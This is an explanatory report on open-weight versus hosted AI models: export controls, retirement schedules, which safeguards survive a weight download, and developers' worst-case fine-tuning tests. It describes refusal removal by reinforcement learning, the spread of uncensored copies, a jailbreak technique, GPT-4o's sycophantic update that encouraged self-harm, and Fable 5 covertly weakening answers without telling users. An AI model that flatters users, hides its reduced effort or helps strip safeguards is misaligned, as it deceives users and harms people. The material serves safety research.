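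Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. According to the administration, Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's head of export controls, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and had not needed a review by other agencies. Four House members from both parties had already sent a letter asking for the evidence and asking whether open-weight models that remained unrestricted had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

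The suspension cut off a model that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. In Britain, the member of parliament Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had lost access to it (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Some businesses may have been using it without knowing. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to check for software that switches to the latest model automatically. But Anthropic's other models kept working, and Fable 5 was only three days old, so few organisations can have come to depend on it. The same order would probably have harmed users much more if the model had been available for a year.

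On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks these commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic warns investors in its share prospectus that similar actions could happen again (*Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, Business Standard, 2026).

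Fable 5 came back with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledges that the filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints from users who found coding more restricted and could not get answers to basic biology questions.

The order's legal basis is uncertain. US rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but Fable 5 users receive only answers, not the model's weights. The department itself has classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could argue that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers (distillation). Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because people can also reverse-engineer source code from a finished program, and the rules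 don't count sharing such a program with a foreigner inside the country as an export.

Handing over the weights probably counts as releasing technology, so a government would have firmer grounds to stop a developer before publication. It can do much less afterward. According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, open-weight models have so far escaped such restrictions because the rules exempt widely disseminated software and nobody can contain the copies.

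### Retirement, silent changes and new rules

Most hosted models disappear because their developer retires them. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days. These are some recent and upcoming cases:

| Model | Date of version | Announcement | Shutdown | Notice |
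|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613) | June 2023 | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 2 months |

GPT-4.1's users are getting only half the notice of its shutdown that OpenAI promises for generally available models, and OpenAI gives no reason in its schedule. Customers' fine-tuned versions shut down together with the model they are based on. OpenAI is also closing its self-service fine-tuning. From 6 January 2027, even existing customers won't be able to start new training there, and eight days later businesses that adapted GPT-4.1 will lose their versions. Tinker's customers, by contrast, can keep the models they fine-tune.

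A model can also change while its name stays the same. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026).

Users could notice the change in GPT-4o, but Fable 5 launched with a restriction they could not see. When someone asked for help building advanced AI models, the service deliberately gave a weaker answer without telling them. Anthropic disclosed this in a 319-page document and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers protested, and within a day or so the company apologised and said it would make the restriction visible, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Anyone who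 tested Fable 5 on such tasks before then could have mistaken the restriction for a lack of ability.

The terms of use can also change. With Fable 5, Anthropic began to require customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. An organisation that isn't allowed to leave its data with an outside company for that long would have had to stay with an older model.

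Version pinning gives customers of hosted models some protection against changes. A program can request a dated version, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, instead of the general name gpt-5, which OpenAI could later point to a newer version. Pinning normally keeps the weights the same, but the host can still change the filters around them. Pinning also doesn't delay retirement, and both names stop working on 11 December.

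### What a fixed copy protects

A downloaded model stays the same until its operator changes it, which is especially useful for research. Since gpt-4-0613 left OpenAI's standard service, researchers can reanalyse the answers that earlier studies saved, but they can't test whether rewording the questions would have changed the results, which they could do with an open-weight model. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1 as a release that made independent safety research on a near-frontier model possible.

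Researchers who want a study to be repeatable have to record the exact model file, the software version, the numerical precision and the settings. They can identify the file by its hash, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if even one weight does. People who run models locally also need to pin the version, meaning set their software to use one specific version, because a developer can replace the files on a download page and a program that always fetches the latest files will then use the new ones. Identical files can still produce slightly different answers on different chips, which may add numbers in a different order and so round them differently, so researchers repeat a test several times and compare averages.

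Users of an open-weight model can also move to another host if theirs drops it. *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026*, from the data company Snowflake, lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 for removal from the company's service on the same day. Customers could find another host for gpt-oss-120b or run the published weights themselves, but they could use Opus 4 only where Anthropic still offered it.

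Z.ai quickly used the Fable 5 suspension to promote GLM-5.2, saying that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment" (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). But Opus 4.8 was a more obvious replacement for people who had just lost Fable 5, because it was still available and did much better than GLM-5.2 in CAISI's tests of programming and hacking. A downloaded model would have been far more valuable if the order had covered everything Anthropic sells.

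A local copy also protects its users only as far as they control the hardware. A European ministry that runs GLM-5.2 on an American company's cloud no longer depends on Z.ai, but the US government could still put pressure on the cloud company. The European Union relies on suppliers outside the bloc for 70% of its cloud computing, according to official figures that Nolan cites. The ministry could avoid this risk by buying its own servers, at the considerable cost described earlier. Users of a local copy are also still subject to the law, and there are proposals in the United States to limit the use of Chinese models there.

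### Flaws that stay in the copies

Central control let Anthropic switch off Fable 5 and also repair the filters for every user at once. OpenAI could likewise replace the faulty GPT-4o for everyone. OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

If someone finds a serious flaw in a published model, the developer can only release corrected weights and announce them. Each operator has to hear about the new version, download hundreds of gigabytes, test the model and put it into service. The developer has no complete list of operators to notify, and nobody can count how many copies still have the flaw. When no repair is ready, a host can take a model offline, but the developer of a downloaded model can only advise people to stop using it.

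Derivatives are harder to repair than plain copies. Suppose the correction changes a table of weights from W to W + Δ. Someone who had earlier adapted the model with LoRA, the cheap fine-tuning method described above, is running W + BA, which does not include Δ. The maker can try combining the two changes:

W″ = W + Δ + BA

A LoRA adapter is trained to work with a model's original weights, so using it with corrected weights requires new tests and may require retraining. Quantised copies also have to be made again from the corrected file, and their makers have no general duty to do this.

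Some models have been modified several times, often by people in different countries. Casper and colleagues warn that any of these people can introduce harmful behaviour, and that a long chain of modifications makes it hard to establish who is accountable. Users of the final model may not know which version of the original it is based on.

With local control, an operator with skilled staff, such as a bank with its own engineers, can sometimes fix a fault without waiting for the developer. A bad update like GPT-4o's also reaches a local copy only if the operator installs it. But a small firm that had a contractor install a model once is more likely to keep running a flawed version.

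### The next version

People who download a model can keep that version, but its developer may decide not to release the weights of the next one. Alibaba has released many open Qwen models, but it launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November 2026 without the weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Users can access that model only as a hosted service.

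The next version of a model may also come late. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had rented Nvidia chips in overseas data centres because they could not import them. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

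A year's wait would leave users far behind closed models. If the length of tasks those models can handle keeps doubling every 5.5 months, it will grow by a factor of about 2.1 in six months and about 4.5 in a year. Moonshot's users could switch to another open model in the meantime, but the rule affects all Chinese developers that rely on such data centres, so many of the alternatives could be delayed too.

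Users of both hosted and downloaded models will have to switch from time to time. OpenAI advises customers to run a representative sample of their own requests on the old and new models and compare the answers, speed and cost before switching. People with a local copy can take as long as they need, because the old model keeps running.

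## Which safeguards survive once the weights are public

An operator can run a local copy for as long as they want, but it has only some of the hosted version's protections. Some safeguards built into the weights are much easier to undo than others.

### Where each safeguard sits

Downloaded weights don't come with the host's filters, monitoring, account controls or customer identity checks. They also don't come with the labels and hidden watermarks that some hosts add to mark text and images as AI-generated. A developer can publish its filters too, but Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who runs the model can leave them out. Tse and colleagues still consider published filters useful because they help prevent accidental misuse, deter unskilled attackers and give businesses a starting point for their own safety systems.

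A model's refusals come with its weights. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it is likely to refuse similar requests. This training changes how the model responds, but the facts it would need for a harmful answer remain in the weights.

Gaps in a model's knowledge also remain after its weights are released. If the training text contained nothing on a subject, the model has no hidden answer for an attacker to uncover. The attacker has to find suitable text and either train the model on it or include it with each question.

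| Safeguard | Where it sits | What happens after a download |
|---|---|---|
| Filters, monitoring, account bans | Host's computers | Absent unless the new operator sets up its own |
| Trained refusals | Weights | Present, but cheap to remove and easy to damage by accident |
| Training meant to suppress knowledge or resist changes | Weights | Present, but usually fails under further training |
| Dangerous material left out of training | Weights, as a gap | Present and harder to undo, but supplied documents can fill the gap |
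| Sensitive knowledge in a removable module | A part of the weights that the developer can withhold | Absent if withheld; tested only on small models |

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned, found that the model broke safety rules much more often without guardrails than through an API that had them. A safety score from tests on a filtered service can therefore mislead people who plan to download the model.

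### How refusals disappear

Removing a model's refusals used to take time and expertise but has recently become much easier, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). In May 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models that people had altered this way with one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) drew on 8,608 repositories, or download pages, of models with altered safety behaviour. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 12,360 repositories on Hugging Face connected with the removal of guardrails. Of these, 3,471 held original modified models and 8,164 held compressed re-uploads. The rest held blends of several models or collections of training examples. One model can appear in many repositories, so the number of distinct models is much smaller. The two studies may have searched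 differently, so the difference between their totals isn't a reliable measure of growth.

One person's work reaches others through the many compressed copies. Compression lets a model run on cheaper hardware, and people who download a compressed copy don't need to know how to change weights. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use, recommend or default to a model without guardrails. As Tse and colleagues note, few people can afford the hardware to run or fine-tune the largest models, so well-resourced groups are the main concern there.

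Repository counts don't show how many people use modified copies or what they use them for. Even the unmodified models tested in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* complied with 19.2% of unsafe requests on average, though modified ones complied far more often.

Removing refusals doesn't teach a model anything new, so the danger depends on what the original had learned. A small model that knows little about viruses still knows little about them afterwards. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between a protected model and a copy without refusals grows with model size. Refusal training that was adequate for last year's open models may therefore hold back much more dangerous ability in this year's, while being just as easy to remove.

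### Losing refusals by accident

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals unintentionally. Tse and colleagues cite research in which ordinary, widely used training examples had this effect. If a law firm fine-tunes a model on its contracts, the model could draft better clauses but also answer requests the original would have refused. This is probably because every example shifts the weights towards the new task, and training on contracts doesn't reward refusals. The firm might not notice, because its lawyers rarely make such requests.

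Fine-tuning open-weight models is common. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) traced how the models on Hugging Face descend from one another and found that 21% of downloads went to models fine-tuned on example answers.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested circuit breaking, a stronger safeguard than refusals. It trains a model so that its internal calculations become scrambled when it processes dangerous material. The protection quickly stopped working after further training on ordinary Wikipedia text.

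Customers who fine-tune through an API face the same problem, and several of the studies that Casper and colleagues cite used these APIs. But the host can still filter the adapted model's inputs and outputs. A firm that fine-tunes its own copy has no such filters unless it sets them up.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Filtering dangerous material out of the training text has so far withstood deliberate attempts to undo it better than any other safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model learned from unfiltered text, and the others from versions without most documents related to biological threats. All had the same design and amount of training, so differences in the results should come from the filtering.

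The filter worked in two stages. First, a program searched every document for terms from a list that another AI model had compiled from 24,453 biology documents. About 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. Second, a small language model trained on examples labelled by experts judged whether each remaining document was really about the dangerous subjects. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the main model.

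The strictest version skipped the second stage and dropped every document the word list flagged. This removed 8.4% of documents from the main training phase and 9.4% from a shorter final phase. A milder version used the second stage in the final phase and removed only 5% of documents there.

The researchers measured what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions. The answers are harmless in themselves but indicate knowledge that overlaps with what a biological attack might require. Random guessing gives 25%, but always choosing the longest answer gave 46%, so the researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also tested 1,076 questions in a harder format that presents each option separately and measures the probability the model assigns to it. The filtered models did no better than chance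 in this format.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered subjects. The training ran for about 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after processing a batch of text. Several hundred steps or fewer had been enough to undo earlier safeguards. The filtered models resisted throughout and outperformed the other defences in all but one comparison. Training on Wikipedia text, which had disabled circuit breaking, did not change the filtered models' scores on the biology questions.

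This attack was modest in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two H200s and used about 1/1,800 as much text as the models' original training data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost, but they expect good training text to be scarcer than compute. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble, though it isn't known how much of it an attacker would need.

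### The side effects and limits of filtering

O'Brien and colleagues found no loss from filtering on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. But their filters also removed many harmless documents. Any damage that standard tests don't detect would most likely affect biologists, whose legitimate questions use the same vocabulary as the deleted text.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models on each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using it, so the two safeguards complement each other. But none of the combinations withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the text.

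O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right document could also read it without a model's help. That is true of their test, because they designed the questions to be trivial for non-experts who had the abstract. It is less reassuring when a layperson can't follow the document, because a model's explanation may then be the main help. Agents that search the web make this limit more important, because they can find documents for users who don't know where to look.

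The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also small, and the researchers never trained them to hold conversations. GLM-5.3 has about 109 times as many parameters. Larger models learn more from each example, so they may need stricter filtering, but Casper and colleagues consider this an open question.

Two results from AI companies are weaker. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training text of an Anthropic test model. Its accuracy on harmful-knowledge questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the share of knowledge above chance that remained was

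(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filter removed about a third of the measured knowledge without a significant loss on the harmless tests. The researchers didn't test whether fine-tuning could restore that knowledge.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues also shows that choosing a filter is hard. A method that used the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at recognising harmful documents in a trial with artificial examples. But when the researchers added it as a second check on real training text, the finished model scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than one trained without any filter. They suspect the artificial examples were too different from real documents.

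According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI's researchers found that filtering the training data had been ineffective in gpt-oss. Developers rarely publish how much text they removed or how they selected it, so outsiders can't tell whether the method itself failed or was poorly applied.

Filtering training data seems to keep a model from learning precise scientific knowledge that appears in only a small share of documents. It works badly against general tendencies, such as producing insults or complying with harmful requests, which require no rare facts. In some tests, models trained on text without toxic material were easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered text. One explanation is that a model needs some examples of harmful behaviour to learn to recognise and avoid it.

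Hacking is a harder case for filtering than biology because attackers and defenders need much the same skills. Anyone who fixes a flaw in a program has to find it first, and most of the relevant knowledge is ordinary programming. Casper and colleagues list hacking among the abilities for which the value of filtering is unknown. Hacking skills removed by a filter might also be easier to restore than knowledge of biological threats, because so much material on computer security is public.

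### Training a model to resist changes

Filtering requires a developer to plan ahead, and correcting a faulty filter requires expensive retraining. Many researchers have therefore looked for ways to protect a model that has already learned the dangerous material. Tamper-resistant training typically simulates attacks on the model and adjusts the weights to make them less effective. A related method, unlearning, is meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model.

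Neither is reliable so far. Tse and colleagues cite findings that unlearning mostly hides knowledge, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken some of the best methods. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found that current defences of this kind largely failed. Stronger resistance can also have drawbacks. O'Brien and colleagues left one well-known method out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate, and because earlier studies found that it made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

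In tests on 6.9-billion-parameter models, circuit breaking held up against several kinds of manipulative prompt and, unlike filtering, made it harder for the models to use supplied documents. It works best when added to filtering and when users don't change the weights.

*Deep Ignorance* also reports a failed attempt to go beyond filtering. The researchers had an AI model rewrite the biology documents with false information and added the rewritten versions to the training text, hoping that false information would be harder to correct than missing information. The false documents brought no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores, possibly because exposure to the subject helped the models guess.

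According to Casper and colleagues, enough further training can undo the safeguards of any model, so the realistic aim is to make this too costly for most attackers. Some researchers want to avoid the problem by encrypting parts of a model so that it runs only with an authorised key. Tse and colleagues note that nobody has demonstrated this on a frontier-sized model. If the developer controlled the key, users would lose some of the independence that leads them to download a model.

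### Knowledge in a removable module

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026), from AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic, describes GRAM, a method that keeps dangerous knowledge in a separate part of the model. A developer could, for example, publish a model without its virology module and offer the complete version only to vetted laboratories through hosted access.

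For each sensitive subject, GRAM adds a small group of extra weights to every layer of a model. When the model trains on a virology text, it uses both its general weights and the virology weights to predict the next token, but the training software sometimes updates only the virology weights. Most of what the model learns about virology therefore ends up in those weights, and deleting them removes it.

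The researchers first tried this on a model with 26 million parameters and a set of children's stories, treating four of the 48 topics, such as aliens, as sensitive. Deleting a topic's module left the model about as bad at that topic as one that had never seen it. They then trained a model with 800 million parameters on general text plus material about virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting modules worked nearly as well as filtering, and fine-tuning the model on harmful data did not easily restore the knowledge. When they tested an unlearning method for comparison, fine-tuning restored nearly all of it.

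With GRAM, one training run produces a model with four modules that the developer can include or leave out in any combination, which gives 16 versions. Producing them by filtering the training data would require 16 runs. GRAM also did better than filtering when the researchers removed the subject labels from half of the training text. A filter lets unlabelled virology texts through to the general model, whereas GRAM still stores much of what they contain in the virology module.

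Roland and colleagues tested seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They compared each model, with its module removed, to an unrestricted model of the same size, and recorded how far through training the unrestricted model had been when it performed equally well. A score of 0.5 on virology, for instance, means that the model without its module does as well as the unrestricted one did halfway through training. By this measure, the results improved with size, because larger models fell further behind their unrestricted counterparts. However, larger models still knew more about the removed subject than smaller ones did, and an attacker would care about that absolute level of knowledge.

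GLM-5.3 is about 150 times as large as the biggest model in these tests. The researchers also haven't worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions, which every commercial model has to do. Anthropic has not used the method in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named modular training as a possible way to make them safer. For now, people who download a near-frontier model can't count on the method.

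### What an operator has to add

How much protection an operator needs to add depends mainly on who can use the model. A researcher working alone on an isolated machine may need very little. A company that offers a chatbot to the public takes over the host's role and has to replace the safeguards that didn't come with the weights. It needs a filter for requests and answers, usually a second, smaller AI model, as well as usage records, staff to investigate suspicious cases and a way to block users. The filter takes up memory and slows down answers. The records can contain the confidential information that led the company to choose a local copy, so it has to protect them as well.

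When a business rents an open model from an outside host, the host decides which filters to run, and the developer's filters may not be among them. Two hosts that serve identical weights can therefore offer very different protection. A customer can ask what the host checks and test the service with a few requests that it should block.

Operators also need to know which copy they have. They can check that a model is unmodified by comparing its hash with that of the developer's original. For a derivative, they have to rely on its maker's description or test it themselves. Someone who installs a ready-made application should check which model it uses, because some applications default to a model without guardrails.

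After fine-tuning a model, the operator should repeat the safety tests, even if the training examples were harmless. A simple approach is to give the model the same harmful and harmless requests before and after fine-tuning. The harmless ones are necessary because a model can also become too cautious. Tse and colleagues advise developers to test again whenever they change the training data, the training method or the tools a model can use. The same rule makes sense for operators, who often change the tools without changing the weights.

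Web search can give a model information the developer left out of its training data. An operator whose staff need only the company's own documents can limit the model to those. If the model has to search the web, the filter should check the retrieved pages as well as the user's question.

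## How a model is tested before its weights are published

Tests of a hosted model reveal little about the risk of publishing its weights, because the host's filters don't come with the weights and users can train the model to stop refusing. On a test about dangerous viruses, a chatbot that refuses every question gets the same score of zero as one that knows nothing about the subject.

A developer therefore has to estimate what the most capable likely user could do with the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to cover malicious fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues explain that question-and-answer tests alone give a minimum for how harmful a model can be, while attacks on the weights better indicate the maximum. Results for the original model also don't carry over to modified copies,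 as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out, so the developer has to consider a range of them.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

In a worst-case fine-tuning test, a developer makes its own model as harmful as it can before release and measures the result. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, which it released in August 2025. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field, they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test.

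According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats.

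*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who understands machine learning, has good training software, can collect specialist examples and can spend at least a million dollars on computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers played this role using OpenAI's best training methods.

They first used reinforcement learning to remove the refusals. Software scored the model's answers, giving high scores for complying with harmful requests, and adjusted the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model still answered graduate science questions about as well as before.

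The researchers also trained the model to use a web browser while it worked on biology problems, some from public question sets and others from OpenAI's own collections. They generated exercises in spotting mistakes in laboratory procedures, because early experiments showed that the model was furthest behind human experts at that task.

They compared the result with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with a version of OpenAI's closed o3 that did not refuse. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests.

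| Biology test | Human experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 80% | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published procedures | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on the stages of creating a threat | 20% | Lower | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Above the model | Lower | Clearly higher |
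| SecureBio's four tests, on average | No single figure | About the same | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |

Testing a model only as released can be very misleading. On the long-answer test, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but the fine-tuned version did better than the experts.

For hacking, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program or server to find a hidden code. They then tested it on professional-level challenges excluded from its training and on five simulated networks. Its score on the professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss could complete a network without hints.

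Fine-tuning probably helped less on the hacking tasks because the original model had never refused them, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing helped the model make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too early. The researchers tried other methods, including training on another model's successful solutions, but none added more than four percentage points.

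Repeated attempts could make up for some of this weakness. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. That might be practical for someone searching downloaded code for flaws, but an attacker who fails hundreds of times on a live system is likely to be noticed.

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either field. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might slightly increase the biological capability already available, without significantly advancing the frontier. Their comparison probably exaggerated gpt-oss's advantage, because they gave special training to gpt-oss but not to the other open models. This strengthens the conclusion that the release added little.

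### Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling

On 15 July 2026, Thinking Machines published Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model that accepts text, images and audio. Inkling-Small followed on 30 July, according to Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026). Since neither model was the most capable available, the company mainly asked whether publishing them would add material risk beyond that already posed by existing open models. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company investigated this.

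The company's own tests covered weapons and hacking, many other kinds of harmful requests, and harmful prompts paired with harmless ones that looked similar. The paired prompts were in 17 languages and included text, images and audio. The weapons and hacking tests measured what the models knew and whether they could apply it in realistic settings.

Four outside organisations also had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined how the model treated vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being under evaluation. They found no abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open models allowed, and no safeguards meaningfully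 weaker than those models had.

Finally, Thinking Machines fine-tuned variants of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran the weapons and hacking tests again. The variants gave no new help in these areas and remained comparable to existing open models. The company reports this result without scores, so outsiders can't tell how close the comparison was.

Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports safety scores for the unmodified model. On StrongREJECT, Inkling and the eight open and closed models compared with it all scored between 98.0% and 99.8%. On FORTRESS, which uses adversarial prompts, Inkling scored 78.0% and DeepSeek's V4-Pro only 36.0%. FORTRESS separates the models much better, but both tests mainly measure behaviour that a user can train away, so refusal tests are a poor basis for deciding whether to publish weights.

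### What the two designs can show

Thinking Machines' variants reveal abilities that refusals had hidden, but not what a skilled team could add through specialist training, which OpenAI tried to measure. The difference may be smaller than it seems, because most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browser. A developer who removes the refusals and tests the model with good tools could therefore find much of the danger at a far lower cost. This may not hold for a model with less general training than gpt-oss, because specialist training might add more to it.

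Thinking Machines' assessment was broader. A study of biology and hacking would not show whether a model encourages self-harm or answers a harmful question when a user asks it aloud. Outside testers also have less reason than the developer to stop testing once the results seem good enough, although Thinking Machines chose the testers and decided what to publish.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes tests of a programming model with 32 billion parameters. Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of the tests because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. Given up to ten attempts at each of 40 hacking challenges, the model solved 10, the same as Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and one fewer than gpt-oss-120b. None of the four models tested fully broke into any of ten more realistic practice machines. Meta concluded that the release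 was unlikely to add meaningful risk.

The conclusion is plausible for a small model that mostly scored at or below its peers, but it rests on a weak assumption. People without that expertise can download copies whose safeguards someone else has removed. Meta also noticed that gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave general advice about a challenge instead of attempting it, which may be a mild form of refusal. If so, the comparison partly measured the model's tendency to refuse. Meta plans to include malicious fine-tuning in later tests.

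### Risk compared with what

OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Meta all based their conclusions partly on marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

The second term depends on what people could use if the developer did not publish the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) mentions closed models and other technologies as possible alternatives. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) adds human performance, the developer's previous model and the state of the world at an earlier date.

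Suppose a person with a search engine and textbooks scores 30 on a test of dangerous ability, the best open model scores 55, and the best hosted model scores 70. A new open model that scores 60 adds 30 points over the search engine and textbooks, 5 over the best existing open model, and nothing over the best hosted model. All three comparisons are correct, but a developer who wants to publish has a reason to prefer the last, because it makes the release look safest.

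The gpt-oss results also depend on the baseline. On SecureBio's tests, the fine-tuned model was 3 to 5 points ahead of an open competitor but about level with o3. In hacking, the lag that AISI measured puts open and hosted baselines several months of progress apart.

Using a hosted model as the baseline also requires a judgement about how well the host's safeguards work. OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals to represent an attacker who could get around all of them. An attacker whom the filters and account bans would stop gets much less help from the hosted model, and so gains more from a download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which proposed a framework for assessing the marginal risk of open models, warns against the opposite error of assuming that closed releases are inherently safer. The developer has to find out how well existing defences work and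 how easily defenders could improve them in response to the new model.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends naming the groups that a decision affects and listing each group's alternatives. A government's hackers may have excellent models of their own, whereas a small criminal gang may have only what it can download. Withholding a model might then delay the gang but not the government, a difference that an average over all attackers would hide.

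### How small steps add up

Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a danger test, and every developer may publish a model that scores up to 2 points higher than the best one already available. Five developers publish in turn, and each uses the full allowance.

| Release | Best score already available | New model's score | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 42 | 2 | 2 |
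| 2 | 42 | 44 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 44 | 46 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 46 | 48 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 48 | 50 | 2 | 10 |

Everyone has kept to the rule, but the total has risen by 10 points. If 45 was the most that society could safely tolerate, the third release crossed that line, and the rule would not have alerted its developer. Ten more points on a test don't necessarily mean a proportional increase in harm, because the effect depends on whether the model can now do a task that used to stop attackers. But a rule based only on the latest step can't show when that happens either.

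Measurement error makes the problem worse. Some of the intervals in OpenAI's study were several percentage points wide. If each score in the example is uncertain by 3 points in either direction, all five developers can honestly report no clear increase over the best existing model. Only a comparison of the fifth model with the starting point would clearly show the rise from 40 to 50.

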